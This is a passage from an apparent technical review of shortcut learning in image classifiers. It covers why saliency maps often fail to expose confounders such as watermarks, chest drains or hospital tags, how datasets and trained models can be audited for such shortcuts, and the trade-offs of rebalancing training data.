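Clark and colleagues tested whether saliency maps give weight to watermarks simply because they are conspicuous. They trained some cat and dog networks on images whose watermarks predicted the label, some on images with watermarks spread evenly over both classes, and some on images without watermarks. They then used five attribution methods to make saliency maps of the same test pictures with and without a watermark, and divided the average weight of the watermark's pixels by the average weight of all pixels.

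This ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for pictures with one, regardless of how the network had been trained. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained 2% to 3%. The second range slightly understates the effect of training, because the calculation pools pictures with and without a watermark. After accounting for the watermark's presence, whether the watermark had predicted the label explains roughly 5% to 10% of the remaining variation, which is still far too little for a developer to judge a network from a single map.

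Saliency maps highlighted watermarks most strongly in the networks that had never trained on them. This was partly justified, since the unfamiliar watermark made these networks less accurate. The networks trained on evenly spread watermarks are a better control because watermarks did not make them less accurate. Their maps still highlighted the watermark almost as strongly as those of the networks with the shortcut.

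A standard edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network, gave a similar pattern. To separate the effect of edges from that of brightness, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that high numbers meant dark pixels, and trained new networks. The pictures were otherwise the same, and the new networks were about as accurate. With two methods, Gradient SHAP and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the watermark now reduced the weight of the area it covered. This is probably because these methods in effect multiply by the pixel's value, so bright areas gain weight under one coding and lose it under the other.

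These results cast doubt on how much the map contributed in the horse tag case, although the insertion test still shows that the classifier used the tag. Clark and colleagues used the same relevance propagation settings as the horse tag study had used for its neural networks. They tested only one small network design with default settings, so other combinations may do better.

#### Features that help without predicting the label

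A saliency map can also correctly show that a network uses a feature and still suggest a shortcut that doesn't exist. Suppose z is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a watermark adds brightness η, which varies from picture to picture but is unrelated to the animal. A pixel on the animal then has the value x₁ = z + η, and a background pixel under the same watermark has the value x₂ = η.

In a picture of a cat with η = 1.5, x₁ is 0.5, which on its own looks more like a dog. Subtracting x₂ gives −1, the correct answer. The rule x₁ − x₂ is right for every picture, so the best classifier gives the two pixels weights of 1 and −1. A gradient map therefore shows them as equally important, although x₂ alone cannot distinguish cats from dogs. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it helps remove noise from another variable.

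Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyzed how several methods handle a more general version of this problem. Gradients give weight to the suppressor, as do methods that remove or shuffle a feature and measure the loss of accuracy. A method based on each feature's covariance with the classifier's output gives it no weight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that layer-wise relevance propagation also gives weight to suppressors.

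Wilming and colleagues treat giving weight to x₂ as an error, because they define an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the label. But if a map is meant to show what affects the output, giving x₂ weight is correct, since changing x₂ changes the output. The error is to conclude that the classifier has learned a shortcut. Checking whether the watermark is equally common in both classes would help prevent this mistake. Stopping the network from using the watermark could make its predictions worse.

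Suppression does not seem to explain the cat and dog maps. If it did, networks trained on evenly spread watermarks should have given watermarks more weight than networks trained without them, but Clark and colleagues found the opposite.

### The shortcut has no place of its own

A tag in a corner is the easiest kind of confounder to recognise on a saliency map. When the confounder was a blurred background, the maps of networks that relied on it had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 with the ideal map across the three datasets that Adebayo and colleagues used. TCAV also detected blur poorly, even when they tested for it explicitly.

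A shortcut based on overall brightness is even harder to detect with saliency maps, because brightness affects every pixel. Clark and colleagues darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures in one training set. Networks trained on it had an AUROC of 0.97 on test pictures with the same mix, but only 0.64 when brightness was unrelated to the label. To look for the shortcut, the researchers measured how much weight the maps gave to lightness, as opposed to hue and saturation. With four of the five saliency methods, this weight depended mostly on how bright the test picture was, and it was similar for networks with and without the shortcut.

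Sex, race and scanner type can leave traces in images that people cannot recognise. Achara and colleagues report that, in their earlier work on brain scans, classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used signs of the patient's sex and race that people could not interpret by eye. They found this, as in their later study, by comparing saliency maps for the disease with maps for attributes they already suspected.

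A confounder can also occupy the same area as the disease. A chest drain often lies in the space around the lung where the air of a pneumothorax collects, and one cell of a Grad-CAM map can easily cover both. The overlap is even clearer for hospital traces, because Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of a radiograph. A network that recognised the hospital from the texture of the lungs would produce a map centred on the lungs, the area a radiologist would want the network to use.

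### A good map does not ensure a good classifier

If saliency maps revealed poor generalisation, networks with better maps should do better when the confounder no longer predicts the label. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this on two tasks. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the positive training images came from one hospital collection and 10% from another, and the test set reversed these shares. The pneumonia task used the same design, but the confounder was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest.

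They compared ordinary training with several methods that use a mask marking the relevant part of each image. GradMask penalises gradients outside this region. ActDiff makes the network's internal representation of an image similar to that of a copy with the pixels outside the region shuffled. The simplest method trains on the shuffled copies alone. "Overlap" in the table is the area shared by the mask and the top-scoring pixels of an integrated-gradients map, divided by the area that the two cover together:

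| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confounded | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| GradMask, confounded | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff, confounded | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Shuffled copies, confounded | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary, balanced (balanced test set) | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. On the heart task, ActDiff produced better maps than the network trained on balanced data but was a much worse classifier. Viviano and colleagues found a clear link between overlap and AUROC only in synthetic images, where the confounder was a small box in a corner, well away from the crosses the network had to count.

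However, overlap is a crude measure of a map's quality. The mask for the heart task was a large circle that excluded only the edges of the image, and the overlaps for pneumonia were so low that a relationship would have been hard to detect. With ordinary training, balancing the data raised the average overlap from 0.33 to 0.42 for the heart task and from 0.05 to 0.10 for pneumonia. These averages cover 1,000 maps from ten networks, so the training mix may affect maps on average even if no single map shows it. Viviano and colleagues also note that their masks could not prevent a network from using a confounder inside the marked region.

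### Why other studies are more favourable

Other researchers have found that some maps track a network's reliance on a confounder well, and much of the disagreement arises because researchers asked different questions. Sun and colleagues scored maps for a known confounder in images where it changed the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps highlight a tag when the user knows about it, the image contains it and the network relies on it. Their negative results concern cases where the user doesn't know about the tag or the network doesn't use it.

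The attribution methods also differed. The version of SHAP that did well on hospital tags scores whole regions, whereas Gradient SHAP, which Clark and colleagues tested, uses gradients to estimate each pixel's weight. Gradient SHAP's poor results therefore don't show that the region-based version would fail. The confounder's size probably matters too, as Grad-CAM's contrasting results on pasted dogs and radiographs suggest.

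Studies differ most in what they count as success. Saliency maps can give a confounder more weight as networks rely on it more, yet still be useless to someone who sees only one network and has nothing to compare the weight with. The evidence supports using maps to check a suspected, visible confounder, preferably alongside maps from a network trained without it. There is much less support for browsing maps in the hope of noticing a shortcut.

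### When few images carry the confounder

Most of these experiments planted the confounder in a large part of a class. When the share is low, it is even harder to find by browsing maps. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one tagged image, a reviewer needs about 300 maps of randomly chosen positives if 1% are tagged, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. *RoentMod* (2025), which proposes editing radiographs to test for shortcuts, says a drawback of saliency methods is that experts must review large sets of maps by hand.

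False alarms make rare shortcuts even harder to find. Suppose 10 of 1,000 positives carry a tag that the network relies on, and the maps also highlight harmless lettering in 5% of the others. The reviewer would find about 50 harmless marks and at most 10 revealing ones. Researchers have tried to reduce the work of checking maps by grouping those from a whole dataset, as in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026). However, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* warns that methods that summarise a network's activity across a dataset often miss infrequent shortcuts.

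The network's errors are also less helpful for finding the shortcut when few training sheep have a red square. When nearly all of them have one, the developer can notice the shortcut because the network misclassifies sheep without the square. When only 1% have one, the network would instead misclassify cows with the square, and an ordinary test set contains no such cows if the square appears only on sheep.

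## How can a dataset and a trained model be audited for a shortcut?

An audit usually starts with the data, which show what shortcuts a network could learn. Even if only 1% of the sheep pictures in the training set contain a red square, counting the squares in each class would expose the risk, provided someone had recorded which pictures have one. Tests on the trained network are then needed to find out which shortcuts it has learned.

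### Does the attribute go with the label?

Medical images usually come with recorded attributes, such as the patient's age, the scanner and the date. The first step is to tabulate each one against the label, as in the table of drains and pneumothorax, and calculate the odds ratio. Technical details, such as an image's original width, are worth including because they can differ between hospitals or cameras.

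*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a framework that ranks attributes as possible shortcuts. It scores each attribute's utility (how much information it gives about the label) and detectability (how well a network can predict it from the image). An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, unless experts judge it medically relevant.

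Utility is based on mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the attribute. In the hypothetical set of 500 positives and 500 negatives, H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a drain leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty, so drains have a utility of 0.40.

This score can understate rare confounders. If 1% of the positives and none of the negatives carry a hospital tag, the tag's mutual information with the label is only 0.005 bits, about the same as for a feature found on 54% of positives and 46% of negatives. But every tagged image is positive, and networks can learn such marks from a handful of images. G-AUDIT adjusts its scores for chance and for how varied each attribute is, which may change the ranking, but checking the odds ratio and the raw counts as well is safer.

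### Can a network read the attribute from the image?

It is easy to overestimate how well a network detects drains. A network that recognises pneumothorax but cannot detect drains could still predict them with 85% accuracy in the hypothetical set. If it answered "drain" for every patient with pneumothorax and "no drain" for everyone else, it would be right for 400 patients with drains and 450 without.

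G-AUDIT avoids this error by training separate networks to predict the attribute among positives and among negatives. Since the positives all have a collapsed lung, recognising one does not help a network predict which of them have a drain. The networks train on part of the data and predict the attribute for the rest, and the parts rotate until every image has a prediction from a network that did not train on it.

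Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem with a made-up artefact in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method. They randomly labelled some skin-lesion photographs as having the artefact, more often when the lesion was malignant, but left the images unchanged. Networks predicted these labels well above chance because they could recognise malignancy. After the researchers accounted for the diagnosis, the predictions contained no detectable information about the labels.

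The correction did not hide real artefacts. Of the 36 combinations of artefact and bias that Pavlak and colleagues planted, the method classified 32 as visible. The other four all used light image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic networks. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones did more damage when the researchers reversed the link between artefact and diagnosis.

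Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training photographs of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant from benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.86 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.89 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.87 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.17 |
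| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.42 |

The networks could recover the original height and width even though the researchers had resized every photograph to the same dimensions. Height, width and year are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Even a utility of 0.05 can matter. With classes of equal size, it corresponds to a confounder that appears in 63% of one class and 37% of the other, and Bender and colleagues found clear bias at nearly the same imbalance between two photoacoustic devices.

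Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible harm by inserting an easily detected artificial mark into the photographs and training networks with the mark at different levels of utility. They then tested the networks with the mark's link to the diagnosis reversed. When the mark's utility matched that of the top three attributes, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect and their link to the diagnosis rarely reverses completely.

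G-AUDIT can only test attributes that someone has recorded, and the original NIH labels do not include chest drains. Drenkow and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that the procedure would have found drains and X-ray watermarks automatically. Pedersen and colleagues found that labelling drains automatically introduces errors.

### How many images would a person have to look at?

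Someone has to notice an unrecorded confounder before anyone can tabulate it. If a share s of the images contain it, the chance that n randomly chosen images include none of them is (1 − s)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/s. A reviewer needs to look at about 1,500 images for a 95% chance of seeing the confounder at least once if 0.2% of images contain it, and about 15,000 if 0.02% do.

Shares of 0.2% and 0.02% are both realistic. The 100 hard CIFAR-10 pictures with a line through them made up 0.2% of the training set and caused almost total failure on another class. Ten images in a set of 50,000 make up 0.02%.

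Sorting the pictures by class makes a mark confined to one class easier to notice, because the reviewer can compare the classes side by side. It reduces the number of pictures to review only if the reviewer knows which class to check. The 100 marked pictures were 2% of their class, so 150 pictures from that class would be enough, but a reviewer who has to check all ten classes needs 150 from each, which is 1,500 again.

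A reviewer who sees only one tag may not suspect a problem either. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three confounded images, the reviewer needs to check about 6.3/s images, where s is the share that are confounded. At a share of 0.2%, that is 3,150 images. If 1,000 random images contain no confounder, the share is probably below 0.3%, but a set of 50,000 could still contain up to 150 confounded images.

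### The insertion test, step by step

Once there is a suspect, an insertion test gives the most direct evidence of reliance:

1. Collect test images with and without the confounder, from both classes.
2. Make a copy of each image in which only the confounder has changed, removing it where it was present and adding it where it was absent.
3. Run both versions through the network and record the change in predicted probability and whether the answer flips.
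4. Repeat the test with a control edit, such as a random patch of the same size, and with a comparison network whose training data had no link between confounder and label.

Removing a pacemaker from a radiograph requires realistically filling in what was behind it. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. A separate classifier steers the model towards an image with or without the confounder, and an automatically generated mask limits the changes to a small area.

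They tested the method on networks trained with the confounder on 100%, 75% or 50% of the positives. In the 50% sets, confounder and label were unrelated. The middle columns show the average change in the predicted probability of disease:

| Confounder (disease) | Share of positives | After removal | After addition | AUROC, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker (enlarged heart) | 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.58 |
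| | 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 | 0.71 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.73 |
| Chest drain (pneumothorax) | 100% | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.65 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.10 | 0.73 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.71 |
| Ruler (malignant lesion) | 100% | −0.15 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.09 | 0.82 |
| | 50% | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.85 |

At a share of 75%, a test that only removed drains would have missed the drain shortcut, and a test that only added pacemakers would have barely detected the pacemaker shortcut. The AUROC on balanced data would not have revealed the drain shortcut either, because the network trained at 75% scored slightly higher than the one trained at 50%.

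The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Ignoring direction, Weng and colleagues found that pacemaker edits changed individual predictions by an average of 0.15 in the network trained at 75% and 0.12 in the one trained on balanced data. Any edit changes individual predictions somewhat, but in the balanced network the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out.

The method is practical at a new hospital because the test images need no diagnosis, but training the steering classifier requires images labelled for the confounder. The generator may also change signs of disease along with the confounder if the two often occurred together in its training data. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the steering classifier only on images of patients with the disease, but some of their edits still changed more than they intended.

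### A balanced test set

When editing is impractical, developers can collect a test set with equal numbers of images for each of the four combinations of label and confounder, then compare the model's AUROC on aligned images with its AUROC on misaligned ones.

Small cells make this comparison unreliable. The table shows standard errors for classifiers with an AUROC of about 0.73, the level that Kina and Petersen reached for pneumothorax after recalibration:

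| Images per cell | Standard error, misaligned AUROC | Standard error, gap between the two AUROCs | Gap needed (two standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

With 25 images per cell, as in their test set, a developer could detect a severe shortcut but not a moderate one. The rarest cell determines how many images the developer has to check. Only 5% of the hypothetical radiographs show a drain without a pneumothorax, so finding 100 such images would mean checking about 2,000 radiographs for drains.

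A gap also does not prove that the confounder caused it. Weng and colleagues point out that if pacemakers usually appear alongside text markers, we cannot tell from AUROCs which of the two the network uses. An insertion test can separate their effects because it changes only one of them.

### Hiding the relevant part of the image

Insertion tests and balanced sets require the auditor to already suspect a particular shortcut, while masking requires only an idea of where the disease should be visible. If a network can still detect the disease with that region hidden, it must be using other information in the image.

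In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained DenseNet-121 networks on five versions of 93,203 chest radiographs from PadChest: the complete images, images with the lungs hidden, images with only the lungs visible, images with a rectangle around the lungs hidden, and images with only that rectangle visible. The rectangles matter because cutting out the lungs precisely still shows their outline and leaves the heart visible between them.

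Networks trained and tested on images without the rectangle still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. Simple models using only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the remaining edges of the image held more information than those three attributes. A radiology resident shown images without the lungs or the rectangle found only two of 35 conditions. But the resident had not practised on thousands of masked images as the networks had, so some of the cues could be medically meaningful.

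Training on masked images shows that other cues are available, but not that an ordinary network uses them, so Sourget and colleagues also tested the networks trained on complete images. For all five diseases, these networks did better when the precise mask hid the lungs than when only the lungs were visible. This is strong reason to suspect a shortcut, but it isn't proof, because an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs can both be visible outside the mask, and large blank areas are unfamiliar to a network trained on complete images.

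#### A shortcut inside the region

The same test on 1,345 photographs of the retina was reassuring at first. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks scored 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with only the disc hidden. With a rectangle around the disc hidden, they scored 0.44, about the same as guessing.

Sourget and colleagues then changed the size of the mask in one class at a time. When only the disc was visible, slightly enlarging the visible area in the glaucoma images raised AUROC to 1.0. They conclude that the network used disc size, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Enlarging the area also reveals a ring of retina around the disc, so the network may have responded to that instead. In either case, hiding the area could not have revealed a shortcut inside it.

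#### Removing pieces instead of covering them

Vision transformers allow a cleaner version of the test. They process an image as a sequence of patches and accept sequences of different lengths, so a patch can be left out instead of covered with a grey or black square that could itself affect the prediction. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) divide an image into 196 patches, leave out one at a time, and measure how much each omission lowers the network's confidence. They then divide the average drop for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average drop for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means that, per patch, the surroundings affect the network's confidence more than the object does.

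On ImageNet, networks with the same architecture differed greatly in how much they relied on an object's surroundings, depending on how they had been trained. In some classes, many images had influential watermarks or backgrounds. The method needs bounding boxes, and removing one patch at a time can understate the influence of a cue that several patches share. If a watermark covers three patches and one is removed, the network may still recognise it from the other two.

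### Changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute

Age is harder to edit or mask than a tag, and it can be a legitimate clue. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for such attributes, called ShorT. It varies how much information about age a network contains and checks whether its fairness changes too.

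They started with a network that detects fluid around the lungs in NIH radiographs and added a second output that predicts age. Both outputs share the same internal features. During training, the age output can push those features to contain more information about age or, with its effect reversed, less. Brown and colleagues tried 25 strengths with five training runs each, giving 125 networks, and made two measurements on each:

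- Age encoding: they froze the features, trained a simple predictor of age on them and recorded its average error in years. A network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years, and always guessing the average age gave 13.6.
- Unfairness: they measured how steeply the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with the patient's age. A score of 0 means no steady trend, and 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade of age.

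If the network uses age as a shortcut, networks with a larger age error should be less unfair. To check this, Brown and colleagues made two more training sets. They biased one by preferentially dropping older patients without fluid and younger patients with it, and balanced the other by approximately matching the ages of the two classes.

| Training set | Age gap between classes | Average AUROC | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
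|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |

The test's results changed with the mix as they should, and it detected a shortcut even at a gap of three years. On CheXpert, the same approach linked unfairness in detecting enlarged hearts to how strongly the networks encoded the patient's race.

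The experiment also shows that a network can encode an attribute without using it. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with age errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

Brown and colleagues also tested a skin-disease classifier. In its data, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. The classifier encoded age strongly and detected acne less often in older patients, but the correlation was −0.18 and not significant, so they concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. That conclusion is weaker than it looks because the correlation is close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original radiographs, and with about 120 networks the difference could easily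 be due to chance.

ShorT requires age or another attribute to be recorded for every patient, and enough computing power to train many networks. It tests a way of training rather than one finished network. Brown and colleagues say that it detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. The test can also mislead if the added output doesn't change the encoding much.

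### Tests for cues that people cannot see

A linear probe is the easiest way to check whether a network encodes information that people can't see in the images. The auditor freezes the network and trains a simple linear classifier to predict an attribute, such as age, from the outputs of one of its internal layers. This requires only images labelled with that attribute and access to the layer. Probes have found age, sex and race in networks trained only to recognise disease.

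A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe found. The final layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the last features, and if the weights cancel out the information about sex, sex has no effect through those features. A probe could still identify gender from the balanced face network, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* reports a similar result for sex in chest radiographs with a ResNet-50. With an InceptionV3, however, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.88 for the most confounded network to 0.76 for the balanced one, so the same test can be informative for one network and nearly useless for another.

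#### Comparing rankings of image regions

OSCAR, the method introduced in that paper, instead looks for signs that the network uses the attribute. It checks whether the audited network's saliency maps rank image regions similarly to the maps of a network trained to predict the attribute, beyond what a balanced network's maps would explain. It then shuffles the regions 10,000 times to estimate how often a resemblance as strong would arise by chance.

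For the Alzheimer's network, Achara and colleagues divided the brain scans into 95 anatomical regions and found a partial correlation of 0.89. They also reduced the influence of the suspect regions in the trained face and radiograph networks to check whether those regions mattered. This raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75% for the ResNet-50 that recognised blond hair, while shifting the same weights to the wrong places left it at 21% on average. On radiographs, accuracy for the worst group rose only from 26% to 30%, and an InceptionV3 network got slightly worse.

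OSCAR therefore seems better at locating a concentrated cue than a diffuse one. It needs attribute labels, a balanced network, and images in which each body part or facial feature is always in roughly the same place. Because it summarises the whole dataset, it can also miss a shortcut that affects only a small subset.

#### Combining many detectors

In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present a software package that runs many tests on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces to represent images. They benchmarked 13 tests, including probes, clustering and comparisons of predictions between groups, and counted how many flagged a shortcut. The tests need only embeddings and labels, so an auditor can run them without access to the network's internal workings.

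Three of the 13 tests raised an alarm on every artificial dataset that contained no shortcut, so the number of alarms can mislead. Requiring alarms from at least seven of the 12 tests used on artificial data eliminated false alarms but missed the weakest planted signal. On CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 tests flagged sex as a shortcut, or three to five of ten without the three unreliable tests. On MIMIC-CXR, only five or six of the 13 flagged sex, below the threshold of seven used on the artificial data.

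Probes usually detected sex in the radiograph embeddings but never race, while several other tests detected both. Cajas and colleagues suggest that networks encode race in a more complex form that a linear probe misses. They may be right, but their evidence is thin. For most of the MIMIC-CXR networks, only two of the ten remaining tests detected race, and one of those also gave constant false positives on artificial 512-dimensional embeddings. The tests also gave identical results for age and race in every network, which they attribute to yes-or-no thresholds. They caution that detecting an attribute in the embeddings does not show that the network relies on it.

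### Which tests to run first

For a suspected confounder, the cheap tests can rule out some shortcuts before anyone edits an image or trains another network:

1. Label the confounder in a sample of each class, check some of the labels by hand and tabulate the four cells. If it is equally common in both classes, it is unlikely to be a shortcut on its own, though it may still matter in combination with other features.
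2. If it is not plainly visible, test within each class whether a network can detect it. Failure by a capable network makes a shortcut unlikely.
3. Run an insertion test in both directions, with a control edit and a comparison network.
4. If editing is impractical, use a balanced test set with at least 100 images per cell. For attributes such as age or sex, add ShorT or OSCAR if there is enough data and computing power.

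With no suspect, the aim is to find one:

1. Run G-AUDIT on everything recorded about the images, including dates, devices and file properties.
2. Hide the region where the disease or object should be, and see how much performance remains.
3. Look at random images from each class side by side, then at the images the network finds hardest. The hardest ones may include the few confounded images that do most of the harm or, if the confounder is strong, the exceptions to it.
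4. Group the network's errors and look for something the images in a group have in common. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, automate this for chest radiographs, and found that combining different types of data generally worked better than using images alone. Grouping errors cannot reveal a shortcut that causes no errors on the available test images.
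5. Treat whatever turns up as a suspected confounder and start again from the first list.

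## What should be changed in the training data, and what does it cost?

Once an audit has found a shortcut, the most direct remedy is to change the training set so that the confounder no longer predicts the label. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 radiographs, this means making chest drains equally common among patients with and without a pneumothorax. A developer can discard images, give some images more weight, collect new ones or edit the drains in existing ones.

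### Balancing the 1,000 radiographs

The simplest method cuts all four groups to the size of the smallest. Only 50 negatives have drains, so 50 images remain in each group and 200 in total.

Another option is to discard only positives with drains. Drains appear on a tenth of the negatives, so they should also appear on about a tenth of the positives. This means keeping 11 positives with drains alongside the 100 without. The set keeps 611 images, but only 111 are positive.

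Reweighting keeps all 1,000 images and gives each group a quarter of the total weight. Each negative with a drain counts 5 times as much as an average image, each positive without a drain 2.5 times, and each of the other images about 0.6 times.

| | Positives with / without drain | Negatives with / without drain | Total | Share positive | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 200 | 50% | 200 |
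| Fewer positives with drains | 11 / 100 | 50 / 450 | 611 | 18% | 130 |
| Reweighting | 400 / 100 | 50 / 450 | 1,000 | 50% | 461 |

The effective size is the number of images, split evenly over the four groups, that would give as precise an average as the actual dataset when every group has equal weight. If images vary equally within each group, it is 16 divided by the sum of 1/n over the groups, where n is the number of images in a group.

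Reweighting has the lowest variance of the three methods, but 58% of that variance comes from the 50 negatives with drains. One mislabelled image among them has as much weight as eight mislabelled positives with drains.

Keeping 611 images gives a smaller effective size than keeping 200, because only 11 positives with drains remain. This matters less if the classifier is meant to find untreated pneumothoraces. The lower share of positives also reduces every score by about 1.5 in log-odds. An equal shift in all scores does not change AUROC, but a fixed threshold of 50% would miss more patients unless the developer corrected for it.

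### Discarding or reweighting

Reweighting looks better on paper, but discarding often works at least as well for neural networks. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the two on two image and two text datasets, using pretrained networks. They also tested Group DRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest error. These are the worst-group accuracies on three of the datasets:

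| Training | CelebA hair colour | Waterbirds | MultiNLI (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% |
| Equal classes, by reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% |
| Equal groups, by reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% |
| Equal groups, by discarding | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

The differences between discarding and reweighting are about as large as the variation between runs. Discarding did not hurt on Waterbirds, even though equalising the groups left only 224 of 4,795 pictures for training. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helps, because the network starts with useful features for recognising birds.

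Reweighting also depends more than discarding on how the network is trained. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ruled out early stopping and strong weight decay, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and by 1.5 with discarding. Theory explains this difference for a linear classifier that can separate the training images perfectly. Without regularisation, training ends at the same boundary whatever positive weights the images have, but removing images can move that boundary. The best reweighted network on CelebA stopped after about three passes and had been trained on only around 44% of the majority images, so the rest were in effect discarded.

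*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason, also for linear classifiers. The boundary depends on the most extreme images in each group, and if the data have heavy tails (frequent outliers), a larger group tends to contain more extreme ones. Making the groups equal in size removes this asymmetry.

Discarding examples to balance the groups is a poor choice when the confounder affects few examples. In MultiNLI, the confounder is a negation word such as "never", and most examples have none. Making the groups equal in size would leave about 9,100 of 206,000 examples, and both balancing methods scored about nine points below Group DRO. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing hurts more than it helps when the confounder does not dominate the data. A hospital tag on 1% of images would be a similar case.

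Every method in the table needed confounder labels in the validation set to choose settings, even if it did not use them in training. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 10 points for discarding and 17 for group reweighting across the four datasets. A developer who can label only some of the images should therefore start with the validation set.

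### Collecting the missing images

Adding new misaligned images avoids the loss of data. With 350 more positives without drains and 350 more negatives with drains, each class would have 850 images, 47% of them with a drain. But if the hospital's other radiographs have the same mix, only one in 20 is a negative with a drain, so finding 350 of them would require checking about 7,000 radiographs.

The first few images added help most, especially in the smallest group. Adding 50 negative images with drains would lower the odds ratio from 36 to 18, while adding 50 positive images without drains would lower it only to 24.

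#### Why a lower confounded share may not be enough

If no negative has a drain, reducing the number of positives with drains may achieve little. Suppose 400 of 500 positives have drains and none of 500 negatives do. With the earlier correction of half an image, a drain multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 801. Replacing 360 of the positives that have drains with ones that don't lowers the confounded share from 80% to 8%, but a drain still multiplies the odds by 81. Keeping the share at 80% and replacing ten negatives with ten that have drains lowers the factor to 38.

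A lower share means fewer missed diagnoses among untreated patients, because the absence of a drain then has little effect on the prediction. But the classifier would still raise false alarms for healthy patients with drains, just as the networks trained on patched dogs mistook patched ships for dogs.

If counterexamples are unavailable, removing every confounded image is much better than removing most of them. In this example, removing the last 40 changes the log-odds more than removing the first 360. Removing only the hardest confounded images can also work, but it requires knowing which images carry the confounder.

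### Removing or randomising the artefact

A developer can crop out a hospital tag or paint over it and keep the rest of the image. If the tag is difficult to remove, the developer can instead add tags to other images at random. For example, if 20% of positives and no negatives have a tag, stamping one on a random half of the untagged images would put tags on 60% of positives and 50% of negatives. This would reduce the odds ratio between tag and label from infinity to 1.5. The stamped tags would have to look like the real ones, or the network could learn to tell them apart.

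Randomising is less effective for a confounder that is already common. Adding realistic drains to half of the drain-free radiographs in the original table would lower the odds ratio only from 36 to about 7. To bring it down to 1, the developer would have to add drains to a larger share of the drain-free negatives than of the drain-free positives.

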